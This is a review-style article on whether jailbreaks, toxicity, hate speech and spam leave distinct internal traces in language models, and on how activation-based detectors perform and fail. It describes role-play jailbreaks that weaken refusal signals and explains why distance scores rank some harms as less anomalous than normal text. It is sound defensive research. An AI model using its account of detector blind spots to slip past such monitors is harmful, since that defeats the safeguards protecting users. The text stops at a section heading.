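# Whether jailbreaks, toxicity, hate speech and spam leave different traces inside language models, and what this means for detectors

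## Attack types, harm types and how a model's internal signals are read

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into long lists of numbers called activations before it replies. Researchers can record these activations and use them to flag dangerous input. The main advantage is that the check adds little computation, because the model produces the activations anyway. It can also run before any answer appears.

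Such a detector has to catch abuse and junk that people send each other, such as hate speech and spam, as well as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to do what it should refuse. A single detector may be enough if all of this leaves one common mark in the activations, but it will probably miss some of it if there are several different marks. Researchers disagree about whether there is a common mark, partly because they measure different things and call them by the same name.

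### How a request is made and what it asks for

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, separate the harm a response could do from the mechanism someone uses to obtain that response. They treat the two as independent, so any given harm can be sought through many mechanisms, none of which is limited to particular harms. Here, "attack type" means the mechanism, and "harm type" means the harmful content or request.

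A harmless example from *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) shows the difference. One user asks how to get to the point faster in business meetings. Another asks the same question inside a long story about an intergalactic negotiator with a morbid fear of passing time. The second prompt has the form of a role-play jailbreak but contains nothing forbidden.

| Text | Attack type | Harm type |
|---|---|---|
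| Plain question about business meetings | none | none |
| The same question inside a role-play | role-play, in form only | none |
| A role-play around a request for malware | role-play | malware |
| A plain hateful tweet | none | hate speech |
| A text message announcing a fake prize | none | spam |

The tweet and the prize message also differ from the malware prompt in that they contain no request for the model to refuse, so there is no obvious reason for an internal signal tied to refusal to respond to them.

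*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset that combines both plain and adversarial wording with both harmful and harmless content. It contains plain harmful prompts in 13 risk categories, along with versions rewritten using jailbreak tactics collected from real use. It also includes harmless prompts in both forms, because a model trained only on harmful jailbreaks may learn to refuse anything that looks like one. Maple and colleagues tested eight models on plain and rewritten versions of the same harmful prompts. The average rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on the plain prompts to 18.65% on the rewritten ones, but the rate fell in three models. They suggest one possible explanation is that these three models refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks, whatever the prompts contain.

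Harm types also overlap with one another. In *Guardians and Offenders*, a survey of harmful content and language models, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sort harmful content into toxic content, harassment, offensive language and bias, and warn that one text can belong to several of these categories. ToxicChat, a widely used collection of real conversations with a chatbot, has separate labels for toxicity and jailbreaks (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026, *Opir*). Comparing "toxicity" with "jailbreaks" therefore means comparing a harm type with a family of attack types, and some texts belong to both.

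### The path of a text through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that recurs throughout this literature, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer performs two additions:

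h ← h + attention(h), then h ← h + MLP(h)

The attention step consists of attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head compares the current token with itself and the earlier ones, assigns them weights that add up to 1, and brings in a weighted average of information from those positions. This is how information about a request can reach the end of a long role-play two hundred words later. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in that position's vector and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response.

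Reading a signal means choosing a layer and a token position, and both choices affect the result. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, recorded activations over the tokens of the request and over the first few tokens of the model's answer, and got quite different results. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, converted intermediate states into guesses about the next token and tracked the uncertainty of those guesses through the prompt. Their jailbreak signal was clearest at intermediate layers and weaker at the last one. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, found their classes of prompt easiest to separate at the last layer. These two studies measured different quantities, so their results do not conflict, but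 neither supports a general rule about which layer to read.

### Reading a signal from the activations

The simplest way to read a model's internal signals is a difference-of-means direction, which is the average activation of some harmful texts minus the average activation of some normal texts. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with a harmful average of (3, 1) and a normal average of (1, 1). The direction would be (2, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number. A new text at (2.5, 4) would be classified as harmful because its first number is above the midpoint of 2. Its second number, though unusual, would not affect the result.

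A probe learns its direction from labeled examples. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. Training adjusts the weights until most of the predictions match the labels. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, fit such a probe to a single token position about two thirds of the way through the model. Saglam and colleagues trained a six-layer network as a probe to sort WildJailbreak prompts by both wording and intent. It separated harmful from harmless prompts very well (an AUROC of 0.981, on the scale explained below), but the activations of real jailbreaks partly overlapped with those of harmless prompts in the same style. These results come from a single dataset. The general weakness of probes is that training rewards any difference that predicts the label, even an irrelevant one.

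Distance scores need no harmful examples. The detector learns what is usual from a reference set of normal texts and scores a new text by how far it falls from them. *How Language Models Process Out-of-Distribution Inputs* (Saghir, 2026) describes each text by nine trajectory features, which summarize how the model's internal state changes from layer to layer. It then computes a Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to the feature's normal variation and accounts for correlations between features. If normal texts vary by about 1 on one feature and by about 10 on another, a deviation of 5 is large on the first and small on the second. The method assumes that harmful texts lie farther from the reference set than normal ones, which the calculation does not guarantee.

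Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make activations easier to interpret. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a small number of entries in a large dictionary, called SAE latents. Ideally each latent corresponds to a single concept, as *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) explains, and a researcher can identify that concept by reading the texts that activate the latent most. A detector can then use latents instead of raw activations, so people can check what it relies on.

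### AUROC and cosine similarity

AUROC is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random normal one, with a tie counted as half. If three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two normal texts score 0.5 and 0.2, the harmful text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that normal examples tend to score higher than harmful ones.

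Reversing the sign of a score turns an AUROC of 0.42 into 0.58. Saghir insists this is legitimate only if the direction was fixed in advance, since picking the better sign afterwards requires the labels the detector is supposed to predict. The direction can also depend on the model. Nikolenko and colleagues measured a trend that fell for harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen but rose in Gemma, so they set the direction separately for each model using held-out data.

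AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks malicious prompts above normal ones. A working detector also needs a threshold, and a detector with a high AUROC can still catch few attacks at a tolerable rate of false alarms. David and Fomin therefore also report the share of malicious prompts caught when 1% of normal ones trigger an alarm.

Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way, regardless of their length. It is 1 for (1, 0) and (3, 0), about 0.71 for (1, 0) and (1, 1), 0 for (1, 0) and (0, 2), and −1 for exact opposites. Researchers use it to compare the direction for one harm type with the direction for another, and also to measure how much the residual stream turns between one layer and the next. Intuition from two dimensions misleads here. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a similarity of 0.3 between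 two harm directions is far more than chance, though the angle between them is still over 70 degrees. (Real activations are not random vectors, which makes this a rough yardstick.)

### Three questions that run together

When someone writes that two types of harm are "distinct" or "shared" inside a model, the claim may answer any of these:

- Do the two types activate different components?
- Can one readout detect both?
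- Does changing one component affect the model's behavior on both?

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't answer the other two. Suppose, in the earlier example of activations with two numbers, that hate speech raises the first number and jailbreaks raise the second, each through its own attention heads. Although the components are entirely different, a probe that adds the two numbers detects both. Switching off the heads that raise the first number removes the hate speech signal without affecting the jailbreak signal.

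In real models too, though less cleanly, the signals that can be read from a model can differ from those that drive its answers. Chowdhury and colleagues studied requests that a model refused when they were asked plainly but not when they were put inside a role-play. They measured the internal contrast between harmful and harmless requests along the direction it had in plain prompts. In the later layers of three models, this contrast kept 75 to 80% of its strength over the text of the request, but only 9 to 14% where the answer begins. A detector reading the model's internal signals over the request would still have had good evidence to use, even though the model no longer refused.

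The same paper then tests single components in Llama-3.1-8B by replacing their outputs with outputs recorded when one part of the role-play was missing. For the fictional scenario, the largest effect came from three attention heads in one layer, where replacing their outputs cut harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points. For the instructions that follow the request, the largest effect came from an MLP in an earlier layer, at 33.3 points. So components that respond to different parts of a prompt can control the same behavior.

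An edit that affects two types is weak evidence that they share a representation of harm, because it may just make the model refuse more. In another experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues shifted the activations toward their average when the scenario was absent. This reduced harmful answers but also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

A detector's failure can also be hard to interpret. David and Fomin tested whether a malicious direction learned from some text sources would work on a source left out of training. In Gemma, it reached an AUROC of 0.74. When they appended a short instruction asking the model to classify the message, and read the activations there, it reached 0.93. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so the lower score is better evidence about the readout than about whether Gemma represents these attacks in a common way.

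### Traces of the dataset

All of these methods compare one set of texts with another, and the sets usually differ in more than harm. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), a probe study with 29 datasets, the harmful set includes benchmarks of dangerous requests, while the normal set includes the Enron corporation's emails and collections of instructions for chatbots. Saghir takes hate speech from tweets, spam from text messages and toxic examples from chatbot conversations. His jailbreak prompts are about 3.2 times as long as the harmless prompts he compares them with, so he uses length matching, which compares texts only within shared ranges of length. The two sets of prompts also come from different collections, and length matching doesn't correct for that. A "distinct trace" of jailbreaks might therefore reflect the collection they came from.

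*False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes to tell malicious prompts from normal ones, then tested them on versions of the malicious prompts that kept the grammar and length but replaced the harmful content. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Accuracy fell by 60 to 90 percentage points, to 8% in the worst case, because the probes had learned the benchmark's sentence structure and still classified the harmless versions as malicious.

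*When Benchmarks Lie* looks for such shortcuts by training a classifier on SAE latents, retraining it with one dataset left out, and checking whether each latent keeps its weight. If it does, the latent probably tracks something about attacks. If the weight collapses or changes sign, the latent depended on the missing dataset. For example, a latent for email formatting mainly identifies the Enron texts. But shortcuts probably don't fully explain why classifiers do worse on unfamiliar datasets. David and Fomin, reviewing earlier work of this kind, report that classifiers lost 8 to 16 AUROC points on such datasets and that shortcut latents did not causally account for the loss.

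The choice of normal texts matters as much as the choice of harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues found that their signal separated jailbreak benchmarks from everyday prompts better than from harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. The most direct remedy is to write the comparison texts by hand. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart to every harmful request they used, keeping the topic, grammatical form and requested output and removing only the harmful aim. The work is slow, and they later found that one counterpart was still harmful and another was garbled.

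## Nine measurements compared on toxicity, jailbreaks, hate speech and spam

Most studies of harmful text inside language models cover one or two types and use their own model and method, so their results are hard to compare. *How Language Models Process Out-of-Distribution Inputs* (Saghir, first version, April 2026) measures the same nine trajectory features for toxicity, jailbreaks, hate speech and spam on the same model. "Out-of-distribution" here means unlike the normal texts from which a detector learned. The paper is by one independent researcher, uses a small model and contains some inconsistent numbers, but it is probably the most direct comparison of the four types so far.

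The model is Qwen3-0.6B, an open model from Alibaba with about 600 million parameters and 28 layers. The toxic texts come from ToxicChat and the jailbreaks from a public collection of prompts. Each type of harmful text has its own normal texts, such as harmless tweets for hate speech and ordinary text messages for spam. The test used 200 harmful and 200 normal texts per type, plus a separate reference set of 200 to 250 normal texts. All nine features describe how the model processes the input, before it writes an answer.

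### What the nine features measure

Four features describe how sharply the residual stream turns from layer to layer. Write h_l for the vector at the last token after layer l. The basic quantity is the cosine similarity between neighboring layers:

c_l = cos(h_l, h_{l+1})

A value near 1 means that the layer barely changed the vector's direction. The first two features are the mean and minimum of c_l over all layers. If a model had four values, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9, the mean would be 0.75 and the minimum would be 0.4, which comes from the one layer that changed the direction a lot.

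The other two features in this category measure "churn", the share of layers with an unusually large turn. Saghir defines the first as the fraction of layers where c_l is below the median, and the second as the same fraction in the later half of the model. The first definition can't be quite right as printed, since about half of any text's layers fall below its median. Saghir's description in words, a balance between early and late disruption, makes more sense.

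Two features concern all the tokens of a text together. At each layer their vectors form a cloud, and s_l measures how widely that cloud is spread. With bars for averages over layers, the features are the slope of the spread and its standard deviation:

slope = Σ (l − l̄)(s_l − s̄) / Σ (l − l̄)²

standard deviation = √( average of (s_l − s̄)² )

A cloud that widens steadily has a large slope, while one that widens and then contracts can have a slope near zero but a large standard deviation.

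Two more features compare what attention and the MLP add to the residual stream. If a_l and m_l are their outputs at layer l, one feature is the average of cos(a_l, m_l), which shows whether they push in the same direction. The other is the change from early to late layers in attention's share of the total:

r_l = ‖a_l‖ / (‖a_l‖ + ‖m_l‖)

where ‖a_l‖ is the length of the vector. An attention output three times as long as the MLP output gives a share of 0.75.

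The ninth feature is the value of c_l 17% of the way through the model, around the fifth of its 28 layers.

Saghir started with 21 candidate features and removed those that contributed little or nothing to detection. Saghir chose the features using labeled examples of the same four types, so the results below probably overstate somewhat how well they work.

### Text length as a rival explanation

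The jailbreak prompts average 331 tokens and the normal prompts 103. Ranking texts by token count alone gave an AUROC of 0.874 on jailbreaks and 0.919 on spam. Any internal measurement that rises with length will therefore look like a good detector of both.

Scores built on attention weights do rise with length, for a mathematical reason. A head at the end of a text of T tokens assigns weights a_1 to a_T that add up to 1. A common way to summarize them is their entropy, which is high when the weights are even and low when a few tokens get nearly everything:

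H = −Σ a_i ln a_i

If a head attends equally to all T tokens, each weight is 1/T and the entropy H is ln T. Going from 103 to 331 tokens then raises H from 4.63 to 5.80, whatever the text is about. Real heads attend less evenly. If a head puts half its weight on the first token and spreads the other half evenly over the rest, its entropy is ln 2 + ½ ln(T − 1), which still grows with the logarithm of the length, but half as fast.

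Dividing the entropy by ln T removes the effect of length for the perfectly even head but not for the second head, whose normalized entropy falls from 0.65 at 103 tokens to 0.62 at 331. In Saghir's data, normalized entropy also still correlated with length, with an absolute correlation of 0.60 on ToxicChat and 0.69 on the jailbreak set.

Saghir reports the following figures for ordinary attention entropy:

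| Type | Mean tokens, normal | Mean tokens, harmful | Correlation of entropy with length, ignoring sign | AUROC without length matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 32 | 83 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Jailbreaks | 103 | 331 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Hate speech | 27 | 28 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Spam | 21 | 51 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The hate speech row is the most useful because hateful and normal tweets are equally long. Entropy correlates with length about as strongly in tweets as in the other texts, but it barely separates hateful tweets from normal ones.

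Length matching removes most of this advantage. Saghir draws equal numbers of harmful and normal texts from each length range. A range with 90 normal messages and 40 spam messages would contribute 40 of each, and a range with only spam would contribute none. The AUROC is then calculated on all the remaining texts and averaged over several random draws.

After matching for length, the attention-based scores had an average AUROC between 0.491 and 0.527 over the four types, so nearly all of their apparent success came from length. The trajectory features kept much more of their performance. Most of them summarize a fixed number of layers, so a longer text doesn't automatically raise them, and a distance score combining all nine had a correlation with length below 0.25. With matching, the AUROC of this combined score rose from 0.765 to 0.850 on jailbreaks and from 0.828 to 0.848 on spam.

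Length is a real property of jailbreaks and spam, so a working filter can reasonably use it. But counting tokens takes much less compute than reading activations, and a sender can easily change a message's length. When the question is whether harms leave different traces inside the model, length is a confound. Matching on length kept only 30% of the usable spam data, so the spam results describe messages of a length that normal messages also have, and they may not hold for the longest spam.

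### Which features pick up which type

Saghir sorts the nine features into five groups and averages the length-matched AUROCs within each group. The last column shows the difference between each group's highest and lowest average across the content types.

| Feature group | Toxicity | Jailbreaks | Hate speech | Spam | Average | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness (mean and minimum cosine) | 0.537 | 0.499 | 0.564 | 0.751 | 0.588 | 0.252 |
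| Churn (two features) | 0.567 | 0.626 | 0.587 | 0.698 | 0.619 | 0.131 |
| Cloud shape (slope and variation of spread) | 0.526 | 0.755 | 0.540 | 0.516 | 0.584 | 0.239 |
| Attention–MLP balance (two features) | 0.535 | 0.588 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.570 | 0.053 |
| Early-layer cosine (one feature) | 0.445 | 0.622 | 0.602 | 0.640 | 0.577 | 0.195 |

Each type has a different best group: churn for toxicity, cloud shape for jailbreaks, the early-layer cosine for hate speech and smoothness for spam. The contrast between jailbreaks and spam is the clearest. Smoothness reaches 0.751 on spam but is at chance on jailbreaks, while cloud shape reaches 0.755 on jailbreaks and is close to chance on spam. This is the paper's best evidence that two types can leave different traces. (The paper's prose wrongly credits smoothness with the 0.755 on jailbreaks. A later sentence in the same paragraph agrees with the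 table that smoothness peaks on spam.)

Saghir calls a group a specialist if its best and worst AUROCs differ by more than 0.15, and universal otherwise. Smoothness is a specialist, with a difference of 0.252 (0.751 − 0.499), and so are cloud shape and the early-layer cosine. Churn and attention–MLP balance are universal, with differences of 0.131 and 0.053.

The cutoff is arbitrary, and churn is so close to it that its label could easily change with another sample. With 200 texts per class, an AUROC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.03, and matching discards texts, which makes the error larger. Even if a feature worked equally well on all four types, its best and worst estimates would typically differ by about 0.06 by chance. The gaps for smoothness and cloud shape are much larger, at about 0.25.

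The early-layer cosine scores 0.445 on toxicity, which is below chance. Reversing its sign for toxicity alone would raise the score to 0.555, shrink the gap from 0.195 to 0.085, and change its classification from specialist to universal. This reversal requires labels, so "specialist" is reasonable for a detector that must work without them, but too strong as a description of what information the model contains.

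Toxicity and hate speech have no strong feature at all. Their best results are 0.567 and 0.602, so the idea of a specialist feature for each harm really rests on jailbreaks and spam. The same division appeared when Saghir trained a classifier with labels for each type, on six models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters:

| Type | Lowest AUROC among six models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.905 | 0.996 |
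| Spam | 0.853 | 0.934 |
| Hate speech | 0.640 | 0.735 |
| Toxicity | 0.571 | 0.717 |

The paper is inconsistent about how many features these classifiers used. It attributes the results to nine features, but elsewhere reports the same Qwen3-0.6B average, 0.797, for a set of sixteen. The ordering is still informative, because the classifiers scored higher on jailbreaks and spam than on toxicity and hate speech in every model.

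One reason may be that jailbreaks and spam are more distinctive kinds of writing. Saghir counted an average of 13.3 uses of "you" and 8.1 words about prompting, such as "instruction", in each jailbreak prompt, compared with 0.2 and 0 in each hateful tweet. Jailbreaks are much longer, but even per token they use "you" several times as often. Poor labels may also lower the hate speech results. For example, the tweet Saghir prints as representative of the hateful class says that a group is fighting against hate.

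### The universal label and the combined score

A feature with an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on every type would have a gap of zero and qualify as universal, though it would do no better than chance. Attention–MLP balance is close to this, with an average AUROC of 0.570. If the scores of harmful and normal texts followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold on this feature that flagged 1% of normal texts would catch about 2% of harmful ones. Even cloud shape, with an AUROC of 0.755 on jailbreaks, would catch only about 9% of them at the same false-positive rate.

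Single features could still be useful together. Saghir combines the nine into a Mahalanobis distance from the reference set:

d(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ P (z − μ) )

Here z is the list of nine feature values for a text and μ is the average list for normal texts. P, which adjusts for normal variation and correlations, is the inverse of the features' covariance matrix, with a small constant added for stability. After length matching, Saghir obtained these AUROCs with and without the attention–MLP features:

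| Combined score | Toxicity | Jailbreaks | Hate speech | Spam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine features | 0.580 | 0.850 | 0.605 | 0.848 | 0.721 |
| Best set without attention–MLP balance, five features | 0.551 | 0.774 | 0.613 | 0.850 | 0.697 |
| Difference | +0.029 | +0.076 | −0.008 | −0.002 | +0.024 |

The toxicity and hate speech figures depend on reversing the direction of the score, a problem that is the subject of Saghir's October 2026 revision, *Useful Features, Backward Scores*. For jailbreaks and spam, which need no reversal, the combined score beats every single group by about 0.1. Different features respond to these two types, but that doesn't prevent using one score for both.

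Adding the attention–MLP features helps mainly with jailbreaks, which is odd because this group's results hardly vary by type. This suggests that the universal label is a poor guide to what a feature contributes to a detector. The gain on jailbreaks also fits with activation patching in the same paper, which links jailbreaks more to attention than to MLPs.

This comparison doesn't isolate the two attention–MLP features, because the five-feature set also lacks the early-layer cosine and replaces the two spread features with a different one. In a later test, Saghir removed only the attention–MLP features from the nine. The effect on jailbreaks was larger, with the full set ahead by 0.223 on Qwen3-0.6B and by at least 0.069 on each of five models. Effects on the other types were small or mixed.

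A feature that is weak by itself can add a lot to a Mahalanobis distance detector because the distance responds to unusual combinations of values. Suppose two features normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A text that is one standard deviation above average on both has a distance of about 1.0, while a text that is one above on the first and one below on the second has a distance of about 4.5, although neither value is remarkable by itself. Jailbreaks may well disturb the usual relation between attention–MLP balance and the other features in this way, but Saghir doesn't test that explanation directly.

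Length remains a particular concern for this group. Saghir cut normal texts to between 32 and 512 tokens and found that two closely related measures of attention's share correlated with length at 0.63 and 0.71. Length matching should remove most of this effect, but it compares texts within ranges of length, so small differences in length remain inside each range.

### Distance at the last layer

A simpler detector, the nearest-neighbor score, uses only a text's vector at the last layer, not its path through the layers. It measures how far that vector is from those of the closest normal texts in the reference set. Unlike a Mahalanobis distance, it doesn't depend on the overall shape of the reference set. If normal messages form two separate clusters, a text halfway between them gets a higher score than a text inside either one.

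Saghir compared this score with trajectory distance on the four harm and attack types and on two tasks without harm. In one of the tasks without harm, the unusual texts are newsgroup posts on a different topic, and in the other they are requests outside the range an assistant is meant to handle. Last-layer distance did better where the topic or the user's intent changed, and trajectory distance did better on jailbreaks.

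Mahalanobis distance at the last layer shows a similar pattern. It scored 0.605 on jailbreaks, well below trajectory distance at 0.850, but did better on spam, with 0.909 against 0.848. For toxicity and hate speech the two were within 0.04 of each other, but that comparison is hard to use because the direction of the trajectory scores is reversed.

Saghir's interpretation is that the last layer mainly reflects what a text is about, while the trajectory reflects how the model processes it. A jailbreak can be about almost anything, and much of it may be ordinary storytelling, so it doesn't have to end up in an unusual place. Results from seven separate embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector meant to capture its meaning, point the same way. Distances between their vectors gave AUROCs of only 0.10 to 0.48 on jailbreaks, so in all seven models the jailbreaks tended to lie closer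 to the reference texts than other normal prompts did. (Saghir did not match these texts for length.)

Spam fits this interpretation less well. Both the last layer and the trajectory detect it, perhaps because its subject and form are both unusual. The division between content and processing is a useful first guess about jailbreaks, but the four types don't all fit clearly into one category or the other.

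Last-layer distance also takes less computation, because it needs only one vector that the model computes anyway. Recording the attention and MLP outputs took 43% more time than a plain pass through the model, and computing all 39 candidate features made the whole process take about five times as long. Most of that extra time went into unoptimized calculations outside the graphics processor, so a better implementation could probably reduce it a lot.

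### Spam and phishing in other studies

Little other work examines how language models represent spam or phishing internally. Most studies only prompt the model to classify messages. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025), for example, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 and reports over 90% accuracy. Such results show that the models have the information needed to recognise phishing, but not where they represent it or whether that representation overlaps with those of other harms.

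In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral to separate spam and phishing from legitimate email. They then added a single suspicious element to a legitimate message and compared the attention patterns of the two versions. One attention head in layer 6 linked an impersonal greeting to the demand for action in the subject line. Another, in layer 5, linked the words of a threat to each other, and a third, in layer 2, linked the word "here" to a web address made of numbers.

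The paper describes this as causal evidence, which goes too far. It presents only a handful of attention maps and doesn't report switching any of these heads off to see whether detection gets worse. The training may also have created the patterns, so they are weak evidence about an ordinary chat model. The maps do suggest that "phishing" may be several small signals for greetings, threats and links rather than a single phishing signal.

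In the same study, the best-performing model had learned to associate a formal, professional style with legitimacy, which Bobe and colleagues trace to the corporate emails in its training data. When they used the model to check the labels, its confident predictions contradicted 17% of the labels in the Enron collection and 22% in a newer phishing collection. Many of these mismatches may be the model's own mistakes, since no person checked them all.

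Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) provide the closest independent check on Saghir's ordering in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They trained probes for 113 classification tasks, mainly on Gemma-2-9B, a model fifteen times the size of Qwen3-0.6B. A linear probe at the last token reached an AUROC of 0.999 on spam and 0.722 on hate speech, so spam was again far easier to classify, with a different model and method.

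But the spam result may reflect particular words more than deception or unwanted advertising. A single SAE latent separated spam from normal messages with an AUROC of 0.907, and its generated description referred to keywords and phrases about text messaging. In Saghir's data, too, the words that most distinguish spam include "txt", "mobile" and "win". Kantamneni and colleagues also did not match texts for length, and another latent they found classified news articles almost perfectly by responding to length. Their 0.999 is therefore not comparable with Saghir's figures for matched texts.

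Token position seems to matter for hate speech. When Kantamneni and colleagues trained the probe on all the tokens of a tweet, the AUROC rose from 0.722 to 0.812. Saghir's smoothness and churn features use only the last token, which may partly explain the weak hate speech results in the nine-feature comparison.

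## Why one distance score ranks some harms backward

A Mahalanobis distance over the nine trajectory features measures how far a text lies from a reference set of normal texts. Using it as a detector assumes that harmful texts lie farther out. Every anomaly score makes a similar assumption, and for some scores it holds for one type of harm but not another. Saghir gives length-matched AUROCs for two scores, perplexity (how well the model predicts the text) and energy (a summary of the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens).

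| Score | Toxicity | Jailbreaks | Hate speech | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.409 | 0.240 | 0.556 | 0.702 |
| Energy | 0.393 | 0.225 | 0.480 | 0.662 |

Both scores tend to rank spam above normal messages but jailbreaks below normal prompts. In a random pair of one jailbreak and one normal prompt, the normal prompt gets the higher anomaly score about three times out of four.

Reversing the energy score for jailbreaks alone would raise its AUROC from 0.225 to 0.775, higher than the 0.684 for nearest neighbors at the last layer. But an unsupervised detector has no labeled jailbreaks, so it can't learn to reverse the score.

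### A comparison that depends on the direction

The same issue affects one of Saghir's comparisons. Trajectory distance beats nearest neighbors at the last layer on hate speech, by 0.602 to 0.530, but the comparison is valid only if the score's direction was fixed in advance. If the 0.602 is a reversed score, the unreversed figure is about 0.40 and the advantage disappears. Another table in the paper gives a full-trajectory score of 0.484 on hate speech, so the direction is at least uncertain. The nearest-neighbor score of 0.530 is barely better than chance.

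Trajectory distance also scored higher on two collections of jailbreaks, by 0.847 to 0.684 and by 0.764 to 0.691. These margins are mostly larger than those on hate speech, and Saghir took the two collections from separate sources, so the advantage on jailbreaks is better supported.

### Information that the distance doesn't use

The underlying features can carry information even when the distance score is poor. Saghir reports that trajectory distance reached AUROCs of 0.580 for toxicity and 0.605 for hate speech, while a linear classifier trained on labeled trajectory features reached 0.669 and 0.709.

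Reversing the direction of the distance score wouldn't close these gaps of about 0.1, because both of its figures would then fall below 0.5. A distance treats unusually high and unusually low values of a feature the same way, while a linear classifier can learn that toxic texts tend to have high values.

### Splitting the distance into center and spread

A short derivation shows how harmful texts can end up closer to the reference set than normal ones. It starts from the squared Mahalanobis distance, d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ P (z − μ), with the same symbols as before: z for the text's feature values, μ for the normal average and P for the adjustment to normal variation. Let m be the average of some group of harmful texts. The difference z − μ can be written as two steps, from the text to its own group's center and from there to the normal center:

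z − μ = (z − m) + (m − μ)

Substituting this and multiplying out gives three terms:

d²(z) = (m − μ)ᵀ P (m − μ) + 2(m − μ)ᵀ P (z − m) + (z − m)ᵀ P (z − m)

Now average over the harmful group. The first term is the same for every text. The middle term disappears because deviations from a group's own average cancel out. The last term becomes the trace of PΣ, the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries, where Σ is the harmful group's covariance matrix:

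average d² = (m − μ)ᵀ P (m − μ) + tr(PΣ)

The first part measures how far the group's center has moved, and the second measures how widely the group is scattered, in units of normal variation. This split holds whether or not the data follow a bell curve.

For the reference texts, the center term is zero and the spread term is about 9, because each of the nine features contributes about 1. If a harmful group's spread term is below 9, its center has to be far enough from the normal center to make up the difference. Otherwise its texts lie closer to the normal center, on average, than normal texts do.

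The deficit can add up over nine features. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1 in normal texts and 0.8 in harmful ones, so that each harmful variance is 0.8² = 0.64. The spread term is then 9 × 0.64 = 5.76, a deficit of 3.24 from the normal texts' 9. The harmful texts' center could move by 0.6 on all nine features (9 × 0.36 = 3.24) and the two groups would still have the same average squared distance. Yet if both groups followed bell curves, a linear classifier could separate them with an AUROC of about 0.92.

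### A case with one feature

Suppose normal texts have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on one feature, while toxic texts have an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.36. The toxic texts have a higher average, but they are also more tightly clustered.

| Group | Center term | Spread term | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toxic | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

In this invented example, the toxic texts lie closer to the normal center than the normal texts do, although their average is different. If both groups follow bell curves, ranking texts by distance gives an AUROC of about 0.43, while ranking them by the feature's value, as a linear classifier would, gives about 0.67. The example is not evidence about the real features, but it shows that a feature can contain information about a harm even when the distance computed from it tends to rank harmful texts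 as more normal than normal ones.

It also shows that, with a backward score, a threshold that flags the most distant 10% of normal texts would flag fewer than 3% of the toxic ones. A flagged text would then be less likely to be toxic than one picked at random.

Knowing the right direction would help only a little at a strict threshold. Even the feature value most indicative of toxicity is only about twice as common among toxic texts as among normal ones, so no rule based on this feature alone could catch much more than 2% of toxic texts while flagging 1% of normal ones.

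The derivation is about averages, but AUROC measures ranking, so the two can disagree. Suppose every normal text has a squared distance of 9, nine out of ten harmful texts have 6, and the tenth has 60. The harmful average is 11.4, which is higher than the normal average, but the AUROC is only 0.1. A tighter spread can therefore explain a backward ranking, but it doesn't guarantee one.

### An earlier case with images

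Researchers found a similar problem in image models years earlier. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that was trained on photographs of animals and vehicles but assigned higher probability densities to pictures of house numbers than to its training photographs. Many people had expected such models to give unfamiliar images low densities.

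Nalisnick and colleagues give an explanation close to the one above. The house-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less around them, so they fall within the range of the training data. The researchers tested this by making pictures grayer, which reduces their variance, and found that their density under the model rose. Averaging five separately trained models left the problem almost unchanged.

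For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) density, the logarithm of the density is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so a smaller distance means a higher density. The image models are far more complicated, and the analysis of their behavior is an approximation.

A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give higher densities to the photographs. The one-feature example is one-sided in the same way. If the toxic texts are the reference set, their average squared distance is 1, while that of normal texts is (0.25 + 1) / 0.36, or about 3.5. So whether a score ranks two groups backward can depend on which one is the reference set.

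### The direction can change between layers

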